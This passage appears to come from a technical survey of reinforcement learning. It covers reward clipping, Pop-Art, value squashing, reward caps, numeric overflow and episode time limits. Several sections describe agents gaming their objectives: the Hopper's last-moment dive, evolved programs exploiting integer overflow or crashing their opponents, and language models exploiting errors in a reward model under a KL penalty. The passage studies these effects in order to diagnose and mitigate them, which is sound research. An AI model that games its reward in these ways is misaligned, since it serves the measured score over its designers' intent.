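Some preference-based methods also reintroduce the number they were supposed to replace, because they fit a numerical utility function to the expert's comparisons and then train the agent to maximise it. If the expert only ever says that death is worse than a loss of 5 points, a utility of −6 fits the answers as well as −6,000,000 does. To show which number is right, the expert would have to compare gambles, for example by choosing between a stable illness and a treatment with a given chance of cure or death. The expert would then be answering the same question that is asked directly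 in the driving test.

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) offer a way to postpone the decision. Their algorithms, designed for clinical trial data, work with several reward functions at once and find all the non-dominated actions, those that no other action clearly beats. A doctor and patient could then choose among the remaining treatments according to how much risk the patient is willing to take. If an agent has to act alone, its designers must settle the trade-off in advance.

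## Clipped rewards, capped totals and numerical limits

Large rewards cause trouble even when they don't represent infinite values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image. The designers wanted to use one learning rate for every game, but the size of the scores varied greatly between games, so during training they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged.

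Such a network estimates the return from each action, then compares this estimate with a target, which is the reward it receives plus its discounted estimate for the next state. The larger the gap, the more the network's weights change. A learning rate that suits gaps of about 1 point changes the weights far too much when the gaps are in the hundreds, but with a rate that suits gaps in the hundreds, the network barely learns from a gap of 1. Clipping keeps the gaps in different games to a similar size, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for all of them.

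The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. For whole-number scores, this turns every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1, as the 2013 version did. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) lists clipping as part of the standard set-up for Atari agents. Researchers clipped rewards only in training and judged the agents by their real scores. The 2013 agent beat earlier learning methods on all seven games and an expert human on three, but *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

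### Counting rewards instead of adding them

A clipped agent maximises how often it scores, not how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, according to de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2019), in *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the agent has time to eat either five dots or one cherry. The dots are worth 50 points and the cherry 100, but after clipping the dots are worth 5 and the cherry 1. (This ignores discounting, which makes little difference over a few steps.)

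The gap can be much wider, as a single ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. A clipped agent would give up that ghost for two dots. They value a dot at 25 points instead of 10, but the ranking is reversed with either figure. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where all rewards are between −1 and 1.

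As with the robot that cleans three rooms, the reversal matters only when the agent cannot collect everything, for instance because time is short or a detour is dangerous.

Clipping also overrides the designers' choice of penalty. It sets both the gain b and the penalty P to 1 in the risk threshold b / (b + P), so the agent will accept up to a 50 per cent risk of disaster for any reward, whether the designers set the penalty at 60 or 100 million.

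### Why the order of single rewards is not enough

Avoiding the ties that clipping creates is not enough to fix the problem, because the agent is trained on sums of rewards, and a function that preserves the order of single rewards need not preserve the order of their sums. For example, if we take the square root of each reward, a cherry scores 10 and a dot about 3.16, so the cherry still ranks above the dot. But five dots total 15.8, so they still beat the cherry.

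In fact, if the agent can collect any number of rewards, only multiplication by a positive constant is safe. To see why, let f be a function that changes each reward and always keeps sums in the right order. Compare k rewards of n points each with a string of 1-point rewards. The k rewards are worth kn points in total, so they should beat kn − 1 single points and lose to kn + 1 of them:

(kn − 1) f(1) < k f(n) < (kn + 1) f(1).

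Dividing by k gives

(n − 1/k) f(1) < f(n) < (n + 1/k) f(1).

This has to hold however large k is, so f(n) must equal n f(1). Any function that shrinks large rewards more than small ones therefore reverses the order of some pair of sums. Whether an agent ever has to choose between those two sums depends on the game.

### Rescaling without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed Pop-Art to keep the benefit of clipping without changing the objective. It leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the targets, using their running mean μ and standard deviation σ to train the network on (target − μ) / σ. To recover an estimate in points, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. The same shift and scale apply to every action, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

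But μ and σ change as the agent improves. Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 10, and the network outputs 2 for some state, meaning 20 points. If the agent then discovers larger rewards and σ rises to 100, the same output would mean 200 points, although nothing about that state has changed. Pop-Art avoids this by adjusting the network's last layer whenever μ and σ change, so that the output falls to 0.2 and the estimate stays at 20. It also updates μ and σ before the network learns from a new target, which limits the damage from a sudden large reward. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, every rescaled target stays between −100 and 100, however large the rewards are.

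They tested Pop-Art with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games. They first measured the size of the gradient, which determines how far the network's weights move in each update. Its typical size varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, by almost four with clipping, and by less than two with Pop-Art alone. They concluded that no single learning rate could work for all the games without clipping or Pop-Art.

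The overall scores hardly favoured either method. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Measured relative to human performance, the median difference was 0.4 per cent in its favour, and the mean difference was 34 per cent because of very large gains on a few games. The results for individual games were much further apart:

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art, unclipped |
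|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over dots, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. This difference is the clearest evidence that the reversal affects real agents as well as worked examples.

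In Time Pilot, by contrast, removing clipping lowered the score. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game on to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the Pop-Art agent did worse partly because both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and so looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead. If so, clipping happened to offset the harm done by discounting.

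Star Gunner needs a different explanation, because the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play. A policy that does this can't be the best one for the real score under any sensible horizon. The agent had failed to learn, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test how clipping changes the objective. The two agents also differed in more than their rewards, since only the clipped agent clipped the errors it learned from.

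### Squashing the value instead of the reward

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, took a third approach. They start from a simplified game of bowling with a single throw. Under clipping, knocking down one pin scores the same as knocking down all ten, so every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. Their remedy is to apply a squashing function to the estimated return instead of to each reward:

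h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The network stores squashed estimates. To compute a new target, the learner unsquashes the estimate for the next state, discounts it, adds the real reward, and squashes the result. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the dots add up to 50 before squashing and the cherry is worth 100. Since h(50) is 6.64 and h(100) is 10.05, the agent correctly prefers the cherry. Because the function always rises with the return, Pohlen and colleagues proved that the best policy is unchanged in any deterministic task, meaning one where chance plays no part.

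The proof doesn't extend to games of chance. Suppose the agent can take 100 points for certain or gamble on an even chance of 240 points or nothing. The gamble is better, since it yields 120 points on average. But the learner squashes the values before averaging them, so the certain option scores 10.05 and the gamble scores half of h(240), or 8.46. The agent would take the gamble only if the prize were about 320 points or more. Squashing the value replaces a preference for frequent rewards with an aversion to risk, which is a milder distortion but can still reverse the ranking of options.

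Their agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games with the same settings throughout. It also learned from human demonstrations, used a longer horizon than earlier agents and had an extra term to keep its estimates stable, so the scores don't show how much the squashing contributed. De la Cruz and colleagues applied the same function to a different learning algorithm. It did best in Ms. Pac-Man when combined with a method for imitating the agent's own past successes, which they took as a sign that telling large rewards from small ones matters in that game.

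Both remedies have trouble when rewards grow during a task. In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) built a version of Pong in which each reward is multiplied by 2 to the power of the player's current score, so that the last point is worth about a million. Agents using Pop-Art and agents using squashed values both essentially failed to learn it. The likely reason is that errors from the high-scoring part of the game outweigh those from the start, and an agent that plays the start badly never reaches the rest. Clipping would reduce the rewards to those of ordinary Pong, which DQN plays well, and would not change the best policy, since winning every point is best in both versions.

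Their solution splits each reward into several bounded parts. The first part covers the first point, the second covers the next 2, the third covers the next 4, and so on. Each part's value is the fraction of its range that the reward fills. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because 1 + 2 + 0.875 × 4 = 6.5. The network learns a separate return for each part, and the agent uses their weighted sum to choose an action. No part exceeds 1, and no information is lost until a reward fills the last part, which takes about 2.1 million points with 21 parts. The method made considerable progress on the modified Pong. On six standard Atari games, it comfortably beat both of the other methods on three and lost to one of them on one.

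### Why clipping often wins anyway

Despite these problems, clipping works well on average in Atari games. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of handling reward size in a single modern agent on 57 games. Clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the others, including Pop-Art and squashed values. They attribute this to the design of many Atari games, which happens to suit an agent that collects many rewards, whatever their size. But they also describe clipping as highly detrimental in some games, and say it makes Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve.

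Schaul and colleagues found that a policy trained on clipped rewards could get a higher total score than one trained on unclipped rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, the game in which the Pop-Art agent had done better by hunting ghosts. The two experiments used different agents and different amounts of training, and Schaul and colleagues ran most of theirs only once per game, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Still, their result shows that knowing clipping reverses the ranking of two policies isn't enough to predict which agent will score more. An agent trained on clipped rewards may score more even though the best policy for those rewards has a lower total score, because the agent may get closer to that policy in training.

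Schaul and colleagues also tried an agent that learned ten value estimates at once, from clipped and unclipped rewards with five discount factors each. Before every episode, a separate rule picked the estimate that seemed likely to give the highest real score. This agent did much better than any agent with a single estimate, provided that the errors of the ten estimates were rescaled to a similar size. Clipping is much less dangerous in this design, because clipped rewards are used only to produce candidate policies, and the rule chooses between them based on the real score.

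### A cap on each step and a cap on the total

Clipping limits how much reward an agent can earn in one step, but not the number of steps in which it can earn reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses capping as a defence against reward hacking and notes that designers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step.

A per-step reward cap can leave score loops intact and sometimes encourages them, because it reduces large one-time rewards but not small repeatable ones. Suppose a household robot receives 500 points in a single step for cleaning the kitchen, which it can do once, and 1 point each time it picks up a sock, which it can then drop and pick up again. With no cap and no discounting, the robot must pick up the sock 501 times to earn more than it would from cleaning the kitchen. With a cap of 10 points per step, it needs only 11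 pickups.

A cap of 50 points on the total removes the attraction of endless repetition. The robot gets its 50 points at once by cleaning the kitchen or slowly with the sock, so even slight discounting favours the kitchen. But a total cap has problems of its own:

- The reward for an action now depends on how much the robot has already earned, so the state has to include a running total.
- Once the robot reaches the cap, it has no reason to do anything useful, or to avoid doing harm, unless penalties still count.
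- The robot avoids gambles near the cap. It would prefer a certain 45 points to an even chance of 100 or nothing, since the gamble is worth only 25 after capping, although it averages 50 before.

The level of the cap matters too. If doing the task as intended earns 60 points and an exploit earns 10,000, a cap of 100 still leaves the exploit ahead, 100 to 60. A cap of 60 makes them equal, but the agent may still learn the exploit if it is easier or quicker. Capping works best against very large, unlikely rewards. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion points is worth 1,000 points on average, but only 0.0001 points with a cap of 100. Capping doesn't help against an exploit that reliably earns an ordinary reward, such as Amodei and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

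### When the computer runs out of numbers

Some bounds exist only because programs store numbers in a fixed amount of memory. If a result is too large to fit, it may wrap around to a small or negative value. For example, adding 1 to 65,535, the largest value an unsigned 16-bit integer can hold, gives 0.

In the 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft with a cable. The simulation gave programs better scores for putting less force on the aircraft. Some programs applied so much force that the calculation overflowed and recorded the force as zero, which earned them a perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes the case.

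The same collection includes a contest between programs playing five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won by playing on extremely distant squares. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include those squares, ran out of memory, crashed and lost.

Both cases involve evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. The search repeatedly keeps the candidate programs that score best and varies them to produce the next generation, so there are no rewards at each step and no discounting. The ranking test still applies because selection depends only on each candidate's score. In the braking case, overflow gave the worst landings the best scores.

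In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter has six digits and returns to zero when it reaches 1,000,000. The agent's reward is the change in the score, so, as Schaul and colleagues explain, an agent that scores enough to reset the counter receives a reward of about −1,000,000. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset, which is surely not what the game's designers wanted. An agent with clipped rewards would receive a reward of only −1 at the reset and carry on. The drop in score also caused repeated collapses in an agent trained with Pop-Art, which adapts quickly to new reward sizes.

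Rounding can also make reward totals wrong, and this is harder to notice. Most programs store rewards as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't represent every whole number above 2^24, or 16,777,216. Around 10^8, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. If a program adds a reward of 1 to a total of 10^8, the result rounds back to 10^8, even if the program does this ten million times. If it sums the ten million rewards first and then adds them to the total, it gets the correct answer, 110,000,000.

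This limits how large a finite stand-in can usefully be. If an agent incurs a penalty of 10^8 and then earns a few single points, a program that adds each point to the running total loses them to rounding, and policies that differ only in those points get the same return. A 64-bit number avoids this for totals up to about 9 × 10^15 but takes twice the memory. The 16-bit format bfloat16, popular for training large networks, is much coarser and rounds 256 + 1 to 256.

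Rounding can also cause errors in the methods that replace clipping. Pop-Art computes the variance of its targets as the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. If the targets are 10,000 and 10,002, this is 100,020,002 minus 100,020,001, so the variance is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both numbers round to 100,020,000 and the variance comes out as 0, so the program would divide by zero. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the variance to avoid such problems. Schaul and colleagues report that their own method needed 64-bit numbers for its variance estimates.

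### Bounding a reward that might be wrong

The large rewards discussed so far have mostly been genuine, since a strike is better than a single pin. Bounding rewards is easier to justify when large ones are likely to be mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, which will score some answers higher than they deserve.

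Designers usually penalize a model for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail to protect against gaming if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially.

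For example, suppose the chance that the original model's answer scores above t is 1/t², so one answer in a trillion scores above a million, and these scores are pure error. Training raises the chance of such an answer to one in a thousand. The average score rises by at least 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(10^9), or 0.02, because 99.9 per cent of the answers are unaffected. The trained model scores far higher while remaining almost identical to the original, and the extra reward is worthless. If the tail were light, with a chance of e^(−t), the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 1,000, and any sensible penalty would prevent it.

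Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. With scores capped at 10, the same change adds at most 0.01 to the average. More generally, if scores lie in a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality implies that a change with KL divergence D can raise the average by at most B√(D/2), so a tiny change can no longer produce an enormous gain. But this bound limits only how much the measured reward can rise, and a model could still make larger changes that exploit errors below the cap.

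Kwa and colleagues also tested existing reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, so heavy tails are more a possible danger than an observed one. Bounding rewards may still help for other reasons. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward used in training should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method subtracts a reference answer's score from the score of the model's answer to the same question, then uses the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They tested it with two language models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, and two sets of human preference data. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods, and it still resisted reward hacking after two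 full passes through the training data.

Under the sigmoid, an answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88. Going from 10 points higher to 20 adds less than 0.00005, so the language model gains almost nothing by pursuing extreme scores. But the bound can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model that always scores 2 points above the reference averages 0.88, while one that scores 10 points above it half the time and matches it otherwise averages 0.75, even though their raw averages are 2 and 5. The new ranking is right if the 10-point scores are errors, but wrong if those answers are excellent.

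Setting the bound where it rarely applies can reduce this problem. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) dropped the usual Atari clipping and rescaled rewards so that returns varied by a standard amount. They then clipped the rescaled rewards to between −5 and 5, but found that rewards almost never exceeded these limits. Such a bound limits extreme values and preserves nearly all real differences between rewards, but it does little to protect against a reward model that often makes moderate errors.

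Losing detail is more worrying at the bottom of the range. Suppose a useless answer scores 10 points below the reference and a dangerous one 20 below. After the sigmoid, their rewards differ by about 0.00005. The language model would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving the dangerous answer instead of the useless one if doing so brought a 1 in 8,000 chance of improving another answer from 0 to 2 points above the reference. Designers who want both a bounded reward and a severe penalty have to keep the penalty outside the bound or set a separate limit on the risk.

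## Time limits on training episodes

A reward that would come after a time limit has no effect on learning unless the learner estimates it, whereas a clipped reward still has some effect. Designers set time limits anyway, for practical reasons. Without one, a simulated robot that never falls would walk forever, and its later steps would teach it little that was new. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restarted each of their simulated four-legged robots after 20 seconds so that it would keep meeting new terrain.

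### Two readings of the same limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. The limit may be part of the task, like the end of a three-lap race, or only a convenience for training, as when a robot that should walk indefinitely is restarted every few seconds in simulation.

Each reading has its own return. Write r(k) for the reward at step k and γ for the discount factor. If the limit T is part of the task, the return from step t is

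r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + ... + γ^(T−t−1) r(T).

This sum has finitely many terms, so γ can be 1. If the time limit is only a convenience, the sum continues until the task itself ends. That may never happen, so γ has to be below 1 to keep the sum finite.

The value updates differ too. The target for a learner that bootstraps is normally r + γv(s′), where r is the reward, s′ the next state and v the current estimate. The two readings make different exceptions:

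- If the limit is part of the task, the target is r alone at every ending, including the time limit, and v depends on the remaining time as well as the state.
- If the limit is a convenience, the target is r alone only when the task itself ends. At the time limit it stays r + γv(s′).

Pardo and colleagues found that researchers often followed neither rule. The researchers' programs used r alone at the limit, as under the first reading, but did not show the agent the remaining time. A robot in a given mid-stride pose has hundreds of rewards ahead of it at step 10 of 300 but only one at step 299. The agent cannot distinguish these two situations, so it learns a single average value for both.

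To this agent, the time limit looks like random termination with a probability that depends on its own behaviour. If the agent stays in the starting state for the whole episode, one in T of its steps from that state ends the episode, whereas if it always leaves immediately, none do.

### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-state task. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn 0 points or jump to state B and earn 1 point. Once in state B, it cannot leave and loses 1 point on every later step. The episode ends after T steps.

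With the time limit and no discounting, an agent that jumps on the last step gets its point and no penalty. Jumping one step earlier yields 1 − 1 = 0, and jumping with ten steps left yields 1 − 9 = −8. The best policy is therefore to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump.

Without the limit, and with a discount factor of 0.99, jumping is worth

1 − (0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = 1 − 99 = −98,

while staying is still worth 0. The limit has made the worst available decision the best one.

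An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't see it must follow the same rule on every step it spends in A. Pardo and colleagues say that when T is more than 1, the best this agent can do is stay there. This is true of deterministic policies. With two steps, an agent that jumps with probability one half on each step in A averages a quarter of a point, but with three steps randomness no longer helps. So if the limit is only a convenience, hiding the remaining time happens to keep the agent out of the trap.

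### Grids, queues and a hopping robot

Pardo and colleagues' first experiment used a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite corner. The agent lost 1 point for each move and none for staying put, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent with a clock learned to go to the nearest goal if it had time and to stay put otherwise. An agent without a clock that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the 50-point goal, which is the right policy if time is unlimited. An agent with neither a clock nor bootstrapping at the limit learned a policy that is wrong whether or not time is limited, because it always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.

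The ordinary agent's estimates show how it goes wrong. It correctly values a cell next to the larger goal at 49. From a cell one step further out, it hits the limit on a third of its moves and bootstraps on the rest, so its estimate is

2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) + 1/3 × (−1) = 31.3.

The same formula gives 19.7 for a cell three steps from the goal and about 12 for a cell four steps away. An agent can't cover four steps in three time steps, so the true value of the farther cell is 0, which the agent gets by staying put.

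Another task puts a car in a slow queue, nine places from an exit that is worth 1 point. Waiting moves the car up one place with a probability of 50 per cent. Overtaking moves it up with a probability of 80 per cent but causes a crash 10 per cent of the time, which ends the episode. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left and no discounting, overtaking is better because it succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for waiting. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary is better. It succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking straight away. The agent that could see the time remaining learned to adapt its choice to it. Agents that could not see it learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and the mixture varied between training runs.

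The best-known result involves Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying up. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before time ran out, which gained a little extra distance. The dive, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish", would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. The agent without a clock did not learn to dive. With a discount factor of 1, its training became unstable, and it learned to stand still and collect the bonus.

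Pardo and colleagues then treated the limit as a convenience, removed the clock and bootstrapped at the end of each episode. They trained agents on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped did much better than ordinary agents, even those trained on 1,000-step episodes. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, or about a second and a half of simulated time, an agent that bootstrapped could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

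Bootstrapping also helped in a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the one that did not.

### Whether the dive is gaming

If the task really is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, the dive is a good strategy. Sprinters lean into the tape for the same reason. If the designers don't want the robot to hit the floor afterwards, their reward is missing a penalty for damage, and changing the time limit would not add one.

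If the robot is supposed to keep hopping, the dive is specification gaming, because it scores higher than continuing to hop under the 300-step objective but lower under the intended one. Overtaking in the queue is similar. With unlimited time and no discounting, a car that always waits is certain to reach the exit, while one that always overtakes reaches it only about 35 per cent of the time.

Showing the agent the clock is therefore the correct remedy under the first reading, but under the second it gives the agent the information it needs to exploit the limit. Hiding the clock does not reliably prevent this. Pardo and colleagues note that observations can contain clues to the time, such as how far the robot has travelled, and that an agent with memory may be able to make up for a missing clock.

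### When a limit is long enough to ignore

Bootstrapping matters less if the rewards after the limit are too small to affect the ranking. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Seen from the start of the episode, the rewards after step T are worth at most

γ^T R + γ^(T+1) R + ... = γ^T R / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and R = 1, the largest possible return is 100. Rewards after the time limit contribute at most 13.4 of that if T is 200, and 0.004 if T is 1,000.

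If the intended returns of two policies differ by more than this bound, the time limit cannot reverse their order, because it lowers the better policy's return by at most the bound and does not raise the worse policy's return. The intended return of the best policy under the limit is therefore within the bound of the highest possible intended return.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) compared over 50 design choices by training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Handling time limits correctly seemed to make no difference to performance. They attribute this to the limit of 1,000 steps and conclude that long limits need no special treatment.

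But a small bound still allows a large loss late in the episode, because the bound measures loss from the start, where later rewards are heavily discounted. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that jumps on step 1,000 has an intended return of −98 × 0.99^999, or about −0.004, compared with −13.3 if it jumps on step 200. The longer limit reduces the loss measured from the start, but the agent still jumps into the trap and loses 98 points measured from the jump.

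The bound also takes the discount factor as given. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that the real goal is the undiscounted return and treat discounting as an aid to learning. No time limit is long enough for an undiscounted goal with no natural end. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, up to 368 of a possible 1,000 points of discounted return come after step 1,000.

In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) run some simulations past the normal limit to get accurate returns for every step before it, including the last. The error bound is largest at the last step, so there must be enough extra steps to shrink it on their own. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula requires 459 extra steps to bring the error down to 1 point out of 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, it requires 6,905 to bring the error down to 1 point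 out of 1,000. The method doesn't rely on estimates, but it takes more simulation time.

Finally, the bound compares true returns, whereas an agent without a clock learns from muddled estimates. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on every step and always reaches the limit. One step in T has a target of 1, and the others have a target of 1 + 0.99v. If the robot cannot tell these steps apart, its estimate settles where

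v = 1 + 0.99 (1 − 1/T) v.

The estimated value is about 91 for T = 1,000 and about 67 for T = 200, while the true value is 100. In a 1,000-step episode, the limit removes only 0.004 points from the return at the start, but the confusion lowers the estimate for every state by about 9 points.

This may help explain why Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, did find significant improvements from bootstrapping at the limit, although their limit was also 1,000 steps. The gains were clearest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reached the limit most readily. Reda and colleagues used a different simulator and a different learning algorithm, TD3, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. TD3 learns repeatedly from a store of past steps. Pardo and colleagues argue that mishandled limits are especially harmful to this kind of learning, because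 the share of episodes that run out of time changes as the agent improves and the stored steps go out of date. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, an ordinary agent did much worse as the store grew, but the size of the store made almost no difference to an agent that bootstrapped at the limit.

### Separate signals in current software

When Pardo and colleagues ran their experiments, the standard software made this mistake easy. OpenAI Gym imposed a time limit by default, and learning programs treated reaching it as an ordinary ending, so Pardo and colleagues had to remove the limit and rewrite part of the learning algorithm. Three years later, Rudin and colleagues still had to modify Gym to detect time-outs, and they noted that Stable-Baselines, a popular collection of learning algorithms, did not distinguish time-outs from other endings.

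Gymnasium still applies step limits by default, but Towers and colleagues gave it separate signals for termination and truncation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field. At least for long limits, that is hard to reconcile with the null result from Andrychowicz and colleagues. A separate signal shows only when to bootstrap, and the learner still needs the right state to bootstrap from and a good estimate of its value.

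### When the estimate is wrong

Getting the right state can be hard because many simulators restart the robot immediately and return the first state of the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast code for computing returns, warns that the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the next episode and cannot be used as the value of continuing the old one. If a program used it that way, a hopper in mid-dive would get credit for the future of a robot standing safely at the start, so bootstrapping would reward the dive instead of discouraging it.

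Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, fixed the handling of time-outs for legged robots by saving the state from just before the restart and recomputing its value every time the learner reuses the step, because estimates from early in training soon become outdated. With these and several other changes, including better starting behaviour and faster spread of reward information, an algorithm that had lagged behind the usual one matched it on seven robots. Because of the other changes, the result does not show how much the handling of time-outs contributed.

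The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real ending. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes this as the most common bug in computing returns and says it teaches the agent "fake continuation values". The value estimate for a fallen hopper would then still include future rewards, so the agent would underestimate how much reward it loses by falling.

Even correct code can bootstrap from a bad estimate. In the Last Moment problem, jumping on the final step has a target of 1 + 0.99v(B), so it looks better than staying unless the agent's estimate for B is below about −1.01. If estimates start at zero, the agent will favor jumping. Two full updates from inside the trap would lower the estimate to −1.99, enough to make staying look better. But an agent that only ever jumps on the last step never takes a step from B, so it never gets those updates.

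The same gap appears if designers combine the two main remedies, showing the agent the time remaining and bootstrapping at the time limit. No step begins with zero time remaining, so the agent has no direct evidence about the value of any such state. A simple table of values would keep its initial values for these states, and if those are zero, bootstrapping at the limit has no effect.

Hopping for a million steps after training on 200-step episodes probably works because hopping is repetitive. The robot's pose at step 200 resembles poses from earlier in the episode, for which the agent has plenty of evidence. If a motor overheated after 1,000 steps, the agent would never encounter the failure in training, just as three-lap episodes never include the racing car's crash. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely, which would help here if some episodes began with a hot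 motor.

An error in the final estimate matters most for decisions near the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate that is 50 points too high adds only 6.7 points to the value of the first state in a 200-step episode, but almost the full 50 to the value of the last few. The agent then has a reason to finish in states it overrates, so the limit creates a new way to score well. Further training may correct the overestimate if the agent also visits those states earlier in an episode.

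It is sometimes better to assume that an agent that ran out of time would never have reached its goal. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) treats this assumption as an error when evaluating robots, calls the error "truncation bias", and reduces it by bootstrapping. But the assumption is correct for some agents. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), agents on a short chain of states learned to go right in one state and left in the next, and some episodes lasted a million steps. The researchers imposed a time limit and did not bootstrap. They argue that this did little harm because fewer episodes ran out of time as the agents improved, whereas in a task with no natural end, every episode runs out of time.

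### Random stopping times

If the time limit is unpredictable, the agent can't exploit the last moment of an episode. Suppose the program stops each episode with a probability of 1 per cent after every step. A reward k steps ahead is then received with probability 0.99^k, so the sum of the rewards has the same average as a discounted return with no time limit. In the Last Moment problem, jumping again scores −98 on average, and the value of the trap doesn't have to be estimated.

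If designers want random stops without this extra discounting, they can give more weight to the steps that are kept. *PS-PPO* (2026), a method for training language models, cuts off its updates at a random step and divides each kept step's contribution by the probability of keeping that step. The average update is then the same as without cutoffs.

Individual updates may be very noisy even if their average is right. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step, a step 200 places ahead needs a weight of about 7.5, and a step 1,000 places ahead needs a weight of about 23,000. If the program also has a fixed maximum length, steps beyond it are never included, and no weight can restore them.

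Leaving out the weights shortens the horizon. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step behaves as if its discount factor were 0.9801, which roughly halves how much the future counts relative to the present. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) measured a related effect in agents that gather information over up to ten turns. When the researchers cut episodes off at the third turn with a given probability, early exploratory actions received less credit, and the reduction grew as that probability increased. An agent trained this way would tend to stop exploring too soon.

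### Setting the final value by hand

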